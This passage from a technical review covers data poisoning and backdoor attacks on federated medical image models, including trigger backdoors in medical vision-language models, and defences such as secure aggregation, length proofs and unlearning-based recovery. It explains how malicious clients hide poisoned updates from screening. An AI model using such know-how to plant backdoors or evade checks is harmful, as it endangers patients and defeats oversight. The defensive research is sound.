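An attack on such a group is called subpopulation poisoning. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied it in centralised training in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a large network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a trained network's activations to sort similar images into 100 clusters. They then added mislabelled images from one cluster, about as many as the training set already had from that cluster. In the worst case, 126 mislabelled images, or 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate for the targeted group by 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-affected groups, the average rise was 62 points, while accuracy on all other images fell by an average of 1.3 points.

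The groups need not match anything in a patient's record. In a set of face photographs, the clusters had rough themes, such as mostly older white men or mostly bearded men, with exceptions. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked groups defined by race and age. Accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 dropped from 100% to 60%, although the network received only the pixels, not race or age. Large networks were easier to attack than small ones. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-affected groups lost 62 points of accuracy in a network with 134 million parameters and 33 in a small one. The researchers suspect that large networks learn more rules that apply only to one group.

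These results carry over to federated learning only indirectly. One hospital in twenty holds 5% of the training images, ten times the share that the attack needed. But the attack also needed about as many false labels as true ones within the group. A hospital can reach that by relabelling alone if it owns most of the portable machines, but not if it holds only a twentieth of the portable images. Scanner types and age groups tend to be concentrated in this way. For example, a children's hospital treats most of the children. The hospital with most of the portable machines would also hold most of the cases that could reveal the failure, so the other nineteen might notice it only when they bought the same machine.

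### An impossibility theorem and its exception

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no learning algorithm can resist subpopulation poisoning. The theorem assumes the following:

- The data fall into $k$ groups that don't overlap, and the learner knows which group each record belongs to.
- There are only two possible labels.
- The learner gives each group a single answer, which it chooses only from the labels in that group so as to make the fewest errors.

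For any dataset of $n$ records, an attacker can then add at most $n/k$ false records and leave the learner with less than an even chance of keeping its original answers. The smallest of the $k$ groups has at most $n/k$ records, and the attacker adds a copy of each with the opposite label. The data now support both answers for that group equally, so the learner can't tell which labels are true.

If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ records, fewer than $2\alpha n$ false records will almost always be enough for the attack. With 1,000 records and a smallest group of 1%, that means fewer than 20. The more varied the data, the smaller the smallest group and the fewer false records the attack needs.

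The third assumption is the most doubtful for neural networks. Earlier theoretical work showed that some simpler methods decide group by group, and offered experimental evidence that neural networks do too. But Jagielski and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the theorem would allow, and no group's accuracy dropped to zero even with twice as many false records as true ones.

The theorem also covers only automatic defences. People who know the right labels can tell the two halves apart, so the researchers suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible solution. They add that whoever builds it has to know which groups might be attacked. This is a good argument for per-category validation with finer divisions, but an algorithm can't choose all the divisions by itself.

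Their tests of automatic defences support the warning. One method, which repeatedly discards the training records that the model fits worst, removed nearly all the damage in two groups but left other groups no better off or slightly worse off. Another found every poisoned face image but also discarded a quarter of the training set, and reduced the damage only from 22 to 19 points. All of these methods inspect the training records, so in a federation only the hospitals could run them.

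### Some groups are much easier to harm

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many false records it took to make a model misclassify at least half of a group. They used linear models, which separate two categories with a straight boundary, and attacked more than 12,000 groups in 1,430 artificial datasets. Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two categories overlapped, but the difficulty varied widely between groups when the categories were well separated. In one well-separated dataset, the false records needed for four example groups ranged from just over 5% of the training set to just under 36%.

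A group was easier to attack when some model could fail on it and still fit the rest of the data well, because the honest records then did little to counteract the attack. The group's size and the model's accuracy on it before the attack didn't predict how easy it was to attack. These findings also held for Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

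A federation could use this to decide which groups need the most test cases. For each group, it could train a model to fail on that group and measure how much worse the model fits the rest of the data. The groups with the smallest difference are the most exposed. Rose and colleagues studied only linear models with centralised training, so this would be a rough guide at best for a neural network that hospitals train together.

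### Gaps between demographic groups

The closest experiments in federated learning concern fairness, meaning how differently a model treats two groups of people. Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, showed that one malicious client could create a very large gap in accuracy between groups. With ten clients, accuracy on two favoured CIFAR-10 categories stayed above 91%, while accuracy on the other eight fell from 90.2% to 0.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 18.9%, so a test of overall accuracy would have revealed the attack. The groups were also ordinary image categories, which per-category validation already separates.

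Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) came much closer to a hidden failure in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*. One of their ten simulated clients trained its model to be accurate while treating two demographic groups as differently as possible. The paper measures this gap by demographic parity, the difference between the shares of each group that receive a positive answer. The table shows the results on the Adult dataset, where a positive answer means a prediction of high income, averaged over ten runs.

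| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one malicious client | Gap, no attack | Gap, one malicious client | Gap, two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.8% | 72.4% | 37.1 points | 44.3 points | 49.8 points |
| Krum | 67.0% | 72.6% | 26.7 points | 38.3 points | 38.9 points |
| Median | 72.4% | 72.0% | 38.7 points | 40.8 points | 42.5 points |
| Trimmed mean | 71.7% | 71.9% | 37.5 points | 41.4 points | 43.2 points |
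| FairFed | 70.8% | 72.3% | 36.8 points | 44.2 points | 49.8 points |
| FairTrade | 70.8% | 70.0% | 2.0 points | 4.9 points | 8.4 points |

The gap widened under every rule, while accuracy rose or stayed within a point of its earlier value. The last two rules, FairFed and FairTrade, are designed for fairness. FairFed adjusts a client's weight according to how far its gap is from the federation's average, but it did no better than plain averaging. FairTrade makes clients balance fairness against accuracy during local training, and it kept the gap small even with two attackers.

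These results have three weaknesses. The paper's headline figure, a 90% increase in bias, refers to a gap that grew from 0.1 to 1.0 points on another dataset. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that always answered "low" would score about 75%, more than any model in the table, unless the researchers balanced the test set. When they divided the data among clients by a personal attribute instead of at random, the attack was no longer hard to notice. Under plain averaging, it raised the gap from 31.4 to 59.1 points but reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 59.6%.

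Demographic parity is also a poor measure for diagnosis. If a disease is twice as common in older patients, a good model should return positive results for them more often. The difference in recall between the groups, called the equal opportunity difference, is a better measure because it counts only people who have the disease.

### Weighting hospitals by their reported gap

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, use that difference as a defence. Each client measures the recall gap $F_k$ between two groups on its own data and reports it, and the server gives the client the weight

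$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant slightly above 1, so every client keeps some influence. The server also clips the length of the updates so that a client can't make up for a small weight with a long update.

Suppose $\eta = 1.01$, nineteen honest hospitals report a gap of 0.10, and the malicious one reports 0.50. The attacker's weight falls from 5% to 0.51/(19 × 0.91 + 0.51) = 2.9%. If the honest hospitals are already unfair and report 0.50, while the attacker reports 0.40, its weight rises from 5% to 5.9%.

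Trivedi and colleagues found both outcomes in tests with three clients, one of them malicious. On credit-card records from Taiwan, the malicious client lost 41% to 54% of its weight in the two main settings when the attack changed its accuracy by less than 4 points. On Adult, the honest clients were so unfair that the attacker got slightly more than an equal share of the weight, until the attack was strong enough to lower the attacker's accuracy by 20 points. Reducing the attacker's weight didn't always help the honest clients, whose recall gap on the Taiwanese data stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every rule. The researchers didn't test FairTrade, which they call the strongest published defence against this kind of attack.

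The method also depends on honest reports, and Trivedi and colleagues say that proving who sent a score doesn't prove that it is correct. Even honest scores can hide a gap between groups. Suppose one hospital has 99 women and one man with a collapsed lung, and the model recognises all of them. A second hospital has one woman and 99 men, and the model recognises none, perhaps because its scanner is different. Each hospital reports no gap between women and men, but across both hospitals the model recognises 99 of 100 women and 1 of 100 men. The server can find this gap only by adding up the counts for each group before it calculates recall.

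### Inputs that no test set is likely to contain

Some groups are too rare to test. *Attack of the Tails* introduced "edge-case backdoors", which make a model fail on inputs that look easy but are unlikely to occur in the training or test data. The paper reports planting them in models for image classification, text recognition, word prediction and sentiment analysis.

If one X-ray in 100,000 shows the targeted feature, a test set of 5,000 images has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 images, and one image with the feature would still be too few to estimate recall reliably.

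The paper also shows theoretically that a training method that resisted every backdoor would also produce models that resist adversarial examples, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a model answer wrongly. Producing such models is a major unsolved problem. A second theoretical result is that an algorithm is unlikely to detect a backdoor if it has a practical running time or learns about the model only from its outputs and gradients. These results concern backdoors in general, so a server may still find a particular one.

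Some failures lie between an edge case and a trigger backdoor. *DBST-FL*, a July 2026 paper on industrial sensors, tested a backdoor that acted on any input close to a chosen cluster, with no visible mark on the input. The attack succeeded on 6%, 12% and 30% of the chosen inputs under three defences. The researchers could measure this because they knew the cluster and prepared 500 matching inputs, which a real server couldn't do.

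### Trigger backdoors in medical models

Dividing the test set more finely doesn't help against a trigger backdoor, because a test set without the trigger can't reveal it, however large the set is. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on federated medical vision-language models, which match images with written descriptions. Five simulated clients started from a pretrained model and trained it on three sets of medical images. The table shows results for two of these, PathMNIST (bowel tissue) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells), at the weakest attack setting. FedAvg is plain federated averaging. FedProx penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, FedBN keeps some normalisation layers local, and FedPer keeps the last layer local.

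| Method and dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy on ordinary images after the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46.0% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
| FedBN, kidney cells | 41.7% | 41.2% | 99.6% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75.5% | 76.0% | 50.7% |
| FedPer, bowel tissue | 75.8% | 82.2% | 9.4% |
| FedAvg, bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| FedAvg, kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

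The danger is clearest in the first two rows, where accuracy on ordinary images barely changed and almost every image with the trigger got the attacker's answer. But these models were weak to begin with, and the evidence from the better ones is mixed. Plain averaging gave the most accurate models without an attack, but their accuracy collapsed under attack, so an ordinary test would have exposed it. On the kidney cells, FedAvg and FedPer both ended at 32.07% accuracy at all three attack strengths. They probably gave nearly every image the same answer, in which case a 100% success rate is little evidence that the trigger worked.

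Looking at the images may not help either. *BAPLe++* (2026) describes an earlier attack on medical vision-language models, outside federated learning, whose trigger was image noise too faint for people to notice. To find a trigger, a server has to examine the model, for example by reconstructing the trigger from it, as the defence for federations without a server does.

A backdoor stays hidden when the model is tested on unaltered inputs. But as Jagielski and colleagues point out, the attacker has to change the input at the time of use as well as the training data. To harm a patient at another hospital, the attacker would need access to that patient's X-ray before the model reads it. Subpopulation poisoning needs no such access, because the model fails on patients in the group without any change to their X-rays. It harms more people with less effort, but a test that separates out the group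 can find the failure.

### Searching for failing groups

The most direct remedy is to divide the test cases more finely. Medical image files usually record the patient's age and sex and the type of machine, so hospitals can often do this without new labels, but finer division requires more test cases. The table shows how many cases of collapsed lung a server needs to detect a fall in recall from 85% to 75% in any one group, with a power of 80% and a 5% chance of a false alarm across all groups. The numbers are for four age bands, two sexes and five types of machine, all equally common.

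| Division | Groups | Cases per group | Collapsed lungs in total | Images at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 91 | 91 | 9,100 |
| By age, by sex and by machine, separately | 11 | 168 | 840 | 84,000 |
| Every combination of the three | 40 | 209 | 8,360 | 836,000 |

The last row calls for more than four years' worth of the federation's X-rays. The middle row is achievable, and it would catch an attack on images from one type of machine but could miss one on portable images of older women. Larger falls need far fewer cases. Detecting a 40-point fall in one of the 40 combinations would take roughly 15 cases per combination, or 600 in all.

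Recorded attributes may also miss the groups that an attack harms most. On the face photographs, Jagielski and colleagues' attack raised the error rate by up to 56 points in groups found by clustering, and by at most 40 points in groups defined by race and age. A server could use the same technique for detection by running the test images through an earlier version of the model that it trusts, clustering them by their activations and measuring recall in each cluster. Clusters from the network's last layer lost an average of 33 points in the five worst cases, compared with 19 for clusters of the raw images, so the last layer's activations are probably the best ones to cluster. But Jagielski and colleagues used clustering only to choose targets, so its value as a defence is an inference.

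Searching many groups for harm soon leaves too few test cases in each. When Jagielski and colleagues raised the number of clusters to 400, some clusters had no images in the test set of 10,000. The search also produces false alarms, because the lowest of many measured recalls tends to fall below the true value by chance. If a sound model has a true recall of 85% in each of twenty groups, and the server tests 50 cases per group, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 75%. The server can correct for this by finding the worst group in one half of its cases and testing only that group in the other half, but this doubles the number of cases it needs.

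Errors that no attacker caused are a larger problem. Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 groups of low-income people in the Adult data by combining up to three attributes, such as education and type of work. In 1,602 of these groups, the model misclassified at least half of the people before any attack. The test set had only 7,692 people, so many of the groups were probably tiny. A hospital federation that ran such a search would find hundreds of suspicious groups, most of them unrelated to any attack.

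Comparing the new model with an earlier one on the same cases removes most of these alarms, because a group that the model has always handled badly shows no change. If the poisoning began in the first round, the federation would again need to set a minimum recall in advance, now for each group. For a rare presentation with four known cases, four cases would be too few to show that any model meets the minimum.

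## Updates the server cannot see one by one

Screening updates and inspecting output rows both require the server to read each hospital's update. Some federations hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal the data used to compute it.

### What an update gives away

With a phone keyboard, the standard example, someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user typed, according to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017).

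Raggio and colleagues tested a medical equivalent in their simulation of four centres. An attacker with access to the server and to a patient's scans tried to work out whether a particular centre had trained on those scans, which would reveal that the person was a patient there. With the individual updates, the attack reached an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. When the server received only sums, the AUC fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. The values far below 0.5 may be chance, since each centre had only 14 to 29 patients. Another attack tried to rebuild the scans from the updates but recovered only rough outlines of the anatomy.

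### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add up their changes to one parameter, which are 10, 2 and −3 in some small unit. They calculate modulo 1,000, so results wrap around from 999 to 0. Each pair first agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know: 412 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 733 for B and C. One hospital in each pair adds the number to its change and the other subtracts it.

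| Hospital | Change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +412 + 250 | 672 |
| B | 2 | −412 + 733 | 323 |
| C | −3 | −250 − 733 | 14 |

The three numbers add up to 1,009, which wraps around to 9, the true sum. A single masked number could stand for any change at all. For client $u$ with update $x_u$ and masks $s_{u,v}$, the message is

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

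and every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus in the total.

If C loses its connection after the others have sent their numbers, its masks stay in the sum, and the server gets 995 instead of 12. The clients therefore exchange shares of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove C's masks. Each client also draws a second mask for itself, which protects C if its message was only late. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

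The masks hide an attack equally well. If A multiplies its change by 20, it sends 862 instead of 672, and both numbers look random. The sum becomes 199 instead of 9, but the server cannot tell that A caused the jump. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that full hiding lets an attacker submit any parameters it likes.

### Which safeguards still work

| Safeguard | What the server needs | Works on masked updates |
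|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Length of each update | Only with a proof |
| Krum, median, clustering | Each update, or the distances between updates | Only inside a joint computation |
| Inspection of output rows | Each client's rows | Only inside a joint computation |
| Per-category test of the combined model | The combined model | Yes |

Andreina and colleagues designed BaFFLe to judge only the combined model so that it works when the server cannot see individual updates. Rules that change only the combined update also work in this setting. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, give the example of Sparsefed, which applies the combined update only to a limited number of selected parameters.

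The federation loses the ability to hold a client responsible. If a test shows that recall has fallen, the server cannot look for the cause in the individual updates. It could repeat the round without one hospital and check whether recall recovers, but if the others sent the same updates again, subtracting the second sum from the first would expose the missing hospital's update.

Masking updates also limits what audit logs can show. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, screen each client's update before combining it with the others, and record a fingerprint of the update and the client's trust score on a blockchain. If the updates were masked, the log could still prove who sent which numbers, but not whether those numbers were harmful.

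### Proving that an update is short

A client can prove that its hidden update respects a length limit. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, do this in four steps:

1. The client sends a commitment to each value $x$ in its update, $c = g^x h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is its mask. The commitment hides $x$, but the client can't later claim a different value.
2. It proves that each value lies within a permitted range, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.
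3. It commits to the square of each value and proves that the squares are correct and add up to less than the limit squared.
4. The server checks the proofs and multiplies all clients' commitments together. This adds up the exponents, so once the server knows the sum of the masks, it can recover the sum of the updates.

The range proof is necessary because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 1,000, for example, the square of 100 is 10,000, which wraps to 0, so a very large update could appear to have zero length.

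A hospital that scales its update by 20 can't produce a valid proof, and the server learns which hospital failed. RoFL then has to abandon the round, because the masks don't cancel without that hospital. The server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median of the update lengths that clients report. These lengths need no proof, since a minority of false reports can't move the median far.

The table shows the time per round with 48 clients. Compression here means training only a smaller set of numbers from which the full update can be calculated.

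| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With length proofs | With proofs and compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 26 s |
| Photographs | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s | 208 s |
| Text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s | not tested |

Clients sent 5 to 37 times as much data as with secure aggregation alone, depending on the task and the version. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the uncompressed figures for photographs and text. Compression lowered accuracy on the photographs from 85% to 82%.

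A faster version limits the largest single value in an update instead of the update's length. The server checks only a random sample of values, which it chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. If 0.5% of the values break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing all of them, however large the model is. This cut the time for photographs to 131 seconds.

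A proof for 262,000 parameters took 157 seconds on a 16-core server and added up to 75 MB per client, and both figures grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Medical models can be much larger. For the 27-million-parameter network of Raggio and colleagues, each hospital would need about 4.5 hours and nearly 8 GB per round, so 200 rounds would take more than five weeks.

Later systems are faster but target small models. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) removes invalid updates without abandoning the round. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a round took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for an earlier system with the same guarantee. The updates had at most about 16,000 values. The design also relies on a committee of 512 clients, which a federation of twenty hospitals doesn't have. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026)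 has clients rescale their updates and commit to both the rescaled values and the original length. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) still describes a trade-off between strict guarantees and the computing burden on clients.

### What a length limit lets through

A hospital that only relabels its images sends an update of ordinary length and can prove it. Lycklama and colleagues measured how much harm an attacker can still do when the length of updates is limited. In some experiments the attacker targeted common inputs, such as trying to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. In others it targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, or Southwest Airlines planes that it wanted the model to label as trucks.

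Without a limit on update size, one heavily scaled update in one round could plant a failure. The limit stopped these single attacks on both kinds of input. It also kept the success rate below 10% when one malicious client attacked common inputs in every round. When that client attacked rare inputs instead, its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs. Honest clients have plenty of ordinary sevens, which pull the model back towards the right answer, but very few European ones.

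Lycklama and colleagues think such persistence is unlikely among randomly selected phones, but a hospital takes part in every round. Its 5% share of the average is also larger than the 2.5% to 3.3% in these experiments. The limit would therefore do little to protect patients with rare presentations.

### Screening inside a joint computation

In EIFFeL, the clients check one another's hidden updates. Each client splits its update, along with a proof that the update passes the check, into random-looking shares and gives one to each of the other clients. A few shares reveal nothing, but enough of them together can rebuild the original. The clients test the proof on their shares, and the server combines their answers with an error-correcting code, so a few false answers can't change the result. The clients then add up their shares of the accepted updates only, and the server uses these totals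 to rebuild the sum of the updates, so an invalid update is left out without stopping the round. With twenty hospitals, the method tolerates up to five malicious ones.

EIFFeL can enforce any check that uses only one update at a time, such as a length limit or a comparison with an update the server computed on public data. It can't enforce Krum, which compares clients' updates with one another. An earlier system, BREA, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distances between them and took about five times as long as EIFFeL with 100 clients.

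With 100 clients, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round when Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed each update to 1,000 values. For a photograph classifier with 273,000 parameters, they kept 10,000 values, which took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB per client. Accuracy was about 7% lower than with the same checks on visible updates. Because the compression mixes all the parameters, a false row for collapsed lung would be as diluted as in the whole update. A federation could instead check only the 512 weights in that row without compressing them, but the published tests covered only whole updates.

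Checking the length limit is easier with two servers. In *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024), each client splits its update between two servers, which together verify that it is within the limit without either seeing the update. The update stays private only if the servers don't share their parts. Lycklama and colleagues report from conversations with industry that companies have struggled to set up this arrangement. Hospitals may find it easier, since two independent institutions could each run one server.

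The trusted hardware that CrowdGuard uses for its clients' tests could also protect screening on the server. Clients would encrypt their updates so that only the screening program could read them. The program could apply any rule, including Krum or row inspection, and release only the combined update. Clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, however, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware.

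### Sums of small groups

The server can also divide the hospitals into random groups and run secure aggregation within each. With four groups of five, it learns four sums, and a scaled update is still obvious. In the earlier example, where honest updates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the average of an honest group has length 0.77, while the average of a group containing an update scaled by 20 has length 4.4.

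Unscaled label flipping is much harder to notice. The squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one was 20% larger than that between two honest updates. When the server receives only averages of five updates, the difference shrinks to 4%, and rejecting the suspicious group would also discard four honest updates.

Repeated grouping can narrow down the suspects. If a per-category test reliably picks out the malicious hospital's group and the server reshuffles the groups every round, an innocent hospital lands in that group with probability 4/19 each round. After three rounds, on average only 19 × (4/19)³ ≈ 0.2 innocent hospitals will have been in the suspicious group every time. But a hospital with no collapsed-lung cases could also lower its groups' recall. The method also gives up some privacy, since Ma and colleagues cite work showing that a server can infer clients' data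 from sums over many rounds if it doesn't choose the sets of clients carefully.

In *zPROBE* (Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023), the server calculates rank-based statistics from the sums of random groups of updates, and zero-knowledge proofs then show whether each hidden update lies within the resulting bounds.

### Noise added for privacy

A sum can still reveal something about a patient, so some federations add random noise. Differential privacy is the formal standard. It compares two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one record. Whatever group $S$ of possible models one picks, the training procedure $M$ has to satisfy

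$$\Pr\big(M(D)\in S\big) - \delta \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr\big(M(D')\in S\big)$$

Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that no single patient changes the result much. In the usual method, each client clips each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds noise to the total.

Both steps weaken a planted failure. But the guarantee itself offers little protection against a hospital that relabels 50 images, because for 50 changed records the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ becomes $e^{50\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 1$, that allows practically any change in the model.

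Noise also makes screening harder. Suppose every hospital adds noise of length 3 to an update of length 1. Noise vectors from different hospitals are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between any two updates grows by about 18. It rises from 1.0 to 19.0 for honest updates and from 1.2 to 19.2 for the malicious one, which shrinks the gap from 20% to 1%. The noise also slows learning, because averaging over twenty hospitals only reduces it to a length of 0.67, while the honest average is 0.72 long.

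Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that noise can hide malicious updates from existing defences, and that cooperating attackers can keep a planted failure strong despite the noise. Every countermeasure the researchers tried reduced accuracy or privacy. The paper's strongest attack needs at least two malicious clients, so a lone insider cannot carry it out.

### What federations use

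Secure aggregation is easy to switch on. Flower, the framework Raggio and colleagues used for their simulation, has a version built in. There appears to be no public account of a working medical federation that adds proofs about hidden updates. Raggio and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of safeguard, but they tested secure aggregation against the privacy attack and the median against poisoning in separate experiments. The two defenses can't run together in their standard forms, because the median needs each hospital's values and secure aggregation hides them.

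## Rejecting a round, rolling back and repairing the model

When a test shows that recall for one category has fallen, the federation can discard the latest round, return to an earlier saved model, remove the responsible hospital and recompute the model without its influence, or train again from the start. Discarding the latest round takes the least work. The choice depends mainly on how long the harm went unnoticed.

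Suppose the twenty hospitals plan 200 rounds, and the server saves the shared model every 25 rounds. Starting in round 120, an employee at one hospital relabels collapsed lungs as normal. Recall for collapsed lung falls by half a percentage point per round, from 85% to 69.5% after round 150, when the server detects the drop.

| Response | Rounds of training to repeat | Poisoned rounds left in the model |
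|---|---|---|
| Discard round 150 | 1 | 30 |
| Return to the model saved after round 125 | 25 | 6 |
| Return to the model saved after round 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Remove the hospital and recompute (FedRecover, below) | about 37 | 0, if the estimates are good |
| Retrain from the start without the hospital | 150 | 0 |

Discarding a round, as BaFFLe does, stops a sudden attack if the validators catch it immediately. But here the model from round 149 already includes updates from thirty poisoned rounds.

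### Which saved version is safe

The last version from before the attack is the one saved after round 100. Returning to it costs the federation 19 entirely honest rounds (101 to 119) and nineteen honest updates in each of the next 31. If the harm begins in round $b$, the server notices in round $d$ and saves a model every $s$ rounds, the loss is

$$\text{rounds lost} = d - s\left\lfloor\frac{b-1}{s}\right\rfloor = 150 - 25 \times 4 = 50$$

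where the brackets mean rounding down. Saving every round would reduce the loss to 31. It would also be cheap, since a model with 27 million parameters takes about 108 MB and 200 versions would fit in 22 GB. The other 31 rounds are the price of slow detection, and more storage can't reduce them.

But the server doesn't know $b$, and *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason a simple rollback may not work. The server could test every saved version on its 50 collapsed-lung cases, but it would expect about 7.5 misses from the round 100 version and 9 from the round 125 version, a difference far too small to notice. If it returned to the newest version that passes the test, it would therefore pick round 125, which includes six poisoned rounds. Going back one version further than the test suggests is safer, unless the hospital's own logs show when the labels changed.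 If the attack began in round 1, every saved version is poisoned and only the starting model is safe.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes Crab, a method that chooses which saved model to restore without using test cases. Once the server knows which clients were malicious, it calculates how sensitive each saved model is to them and returns to the most recent one whose sensitivity is below a threshold. This should help with rare diseases, for which test cases are scarce, but by design the restored model can retain a little poison.

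### Rolling back with the attacker still inside

If the server returns to round 100 and changes nothing else, the false labels are still in the hospital's records, so the harm begins in round 101 instead of round 120. At the same pace, the server detects it around round 131. The version saved after round 125 is poisoned too, so the server goes back to round 100 again, and training never gets much past round 131.

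The federation therefore has to suspend the attacking hospital before restarting training. The per-category test can't identify that hospital, so the server has to screen the updates or inspect their output rows. If the server misidentifies the hospital, the attacker remains in the federation.

### Estimating the honest updates

Deleting the attacker's updates and replaying the stored honest ones isn't enough to repair the model. The honest hospitals computed their updates from a shared model that the attacker had already shifted, so those updates don't fit the cleaned model. When Cao and colleagues replayed the stored updates unchanged, the resulting model's accuracy was close to random guessing.

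FedRecover adjusts each stored update to the new starting point. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient that a client sent in a given round of the original training, $\bar w$ the shared model at that time and $\hat w$ the recovered model in the same round. The server estimates what the client would send now as

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

where $H$ describes how the client's gradient changes when the model changes. For a single parameter, suppose the stored gradient is 0.30, the parameter was 0.50 and is now 0.45, and $H$ is 2. The estimate is 0.30 + 2 × (−0.05) = 0.20.

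Recovery proceeds as follows:

1. During the original training, the server stores every shared model and every client's update.
2. After detection, it drops the malicious clients and goes back to the initial model.
3. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients train as usual. The server compares their new updates with the stored ones to approximate each client's $H$.
4. In later rounds, the server estimates the updates itself and combines them by the usual rule.
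5. The clients train again in every tenth round, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimated update contains an abnormally large value.

In a run of 2,000 rounds, each client trains in 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 of them, plus any rounds with abnormal values. That saves about 89% of the work, and Cao and colleagues measured savings of 88.5% to 88.9% for individual clients in one experiment. The 150 rounds in the hospital example would take 20 + 12 + 5 = 37 rounds of client training, a saving of 75%.

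Cao and colleagues tested recovery with handwritten digits and 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. The poisoned model gave the attacker's answer on 100% of images with the trigger. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced this to 1%, and both had a 7% error on ordinary images. Recovery from an attack on the whole model usually worked even when the detector missed some malicious clients or accused some honest ones. With plain averaging, the recovered model became less accurate than a retrained one once the detector missed 40% of the attackers. Uneven data reduced FedRecover's savings, because more estimates looked abnormal and the clients had to step in more often.

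A server that has its own clean data could instead use it to continue training the poisoned model. In the same tests, this needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much less well when the mix of examples differed from the clients'. Of 1,000 X-rays, only about ten would show a collapsed lung.

### FedEraser and later unlearning methods

Removing a client's influence from a trained model is a form of federated unlearning. It aims to produce a model that performs as much as possible like one retrained without the removed data. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such method, FedEraser, both to meet legal rights to erasure and to undo poisoning.

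FedEraser stores the clients' updates only at intervals, for example every second round. To remove a client, the server goes back to the initial model and steps through the stored rounds. In each one, the remaining clients train briefly on the recovered model. The server then keeps the length of the old update $U$ and takes the direction of the new one $\hat U$:

$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}$$

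With half as many rounds and half as much local training in each, the expected speed-up is fourfold.

Some unlearning methods don't suit repairing a poisoned model. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), a different paper with the same main title, the departing client first reverses its own training, which a malicious client would have no reason to do honestly.

In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the poisoned model instead of the initial one. In their method, FAUN, the server averages the last ten updates of each malicious client. It then shifts each average slightly in the direction that most increases the error on a small clean dataset, to capture the worst harm the client could have done. During the next ten rounds, the server subtracts these shifted averages from the shared model while the honest clients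 keep training. Another 40 ordinary rounds follow.

The table shows their comparison on handwritten digits, after 200 rounds in which six of 20 clients planted a trigger.

| Recovery method | Time | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| FAUN | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| Crab | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| Full retraining | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| FedEraser | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% |
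| FedRecover | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% |

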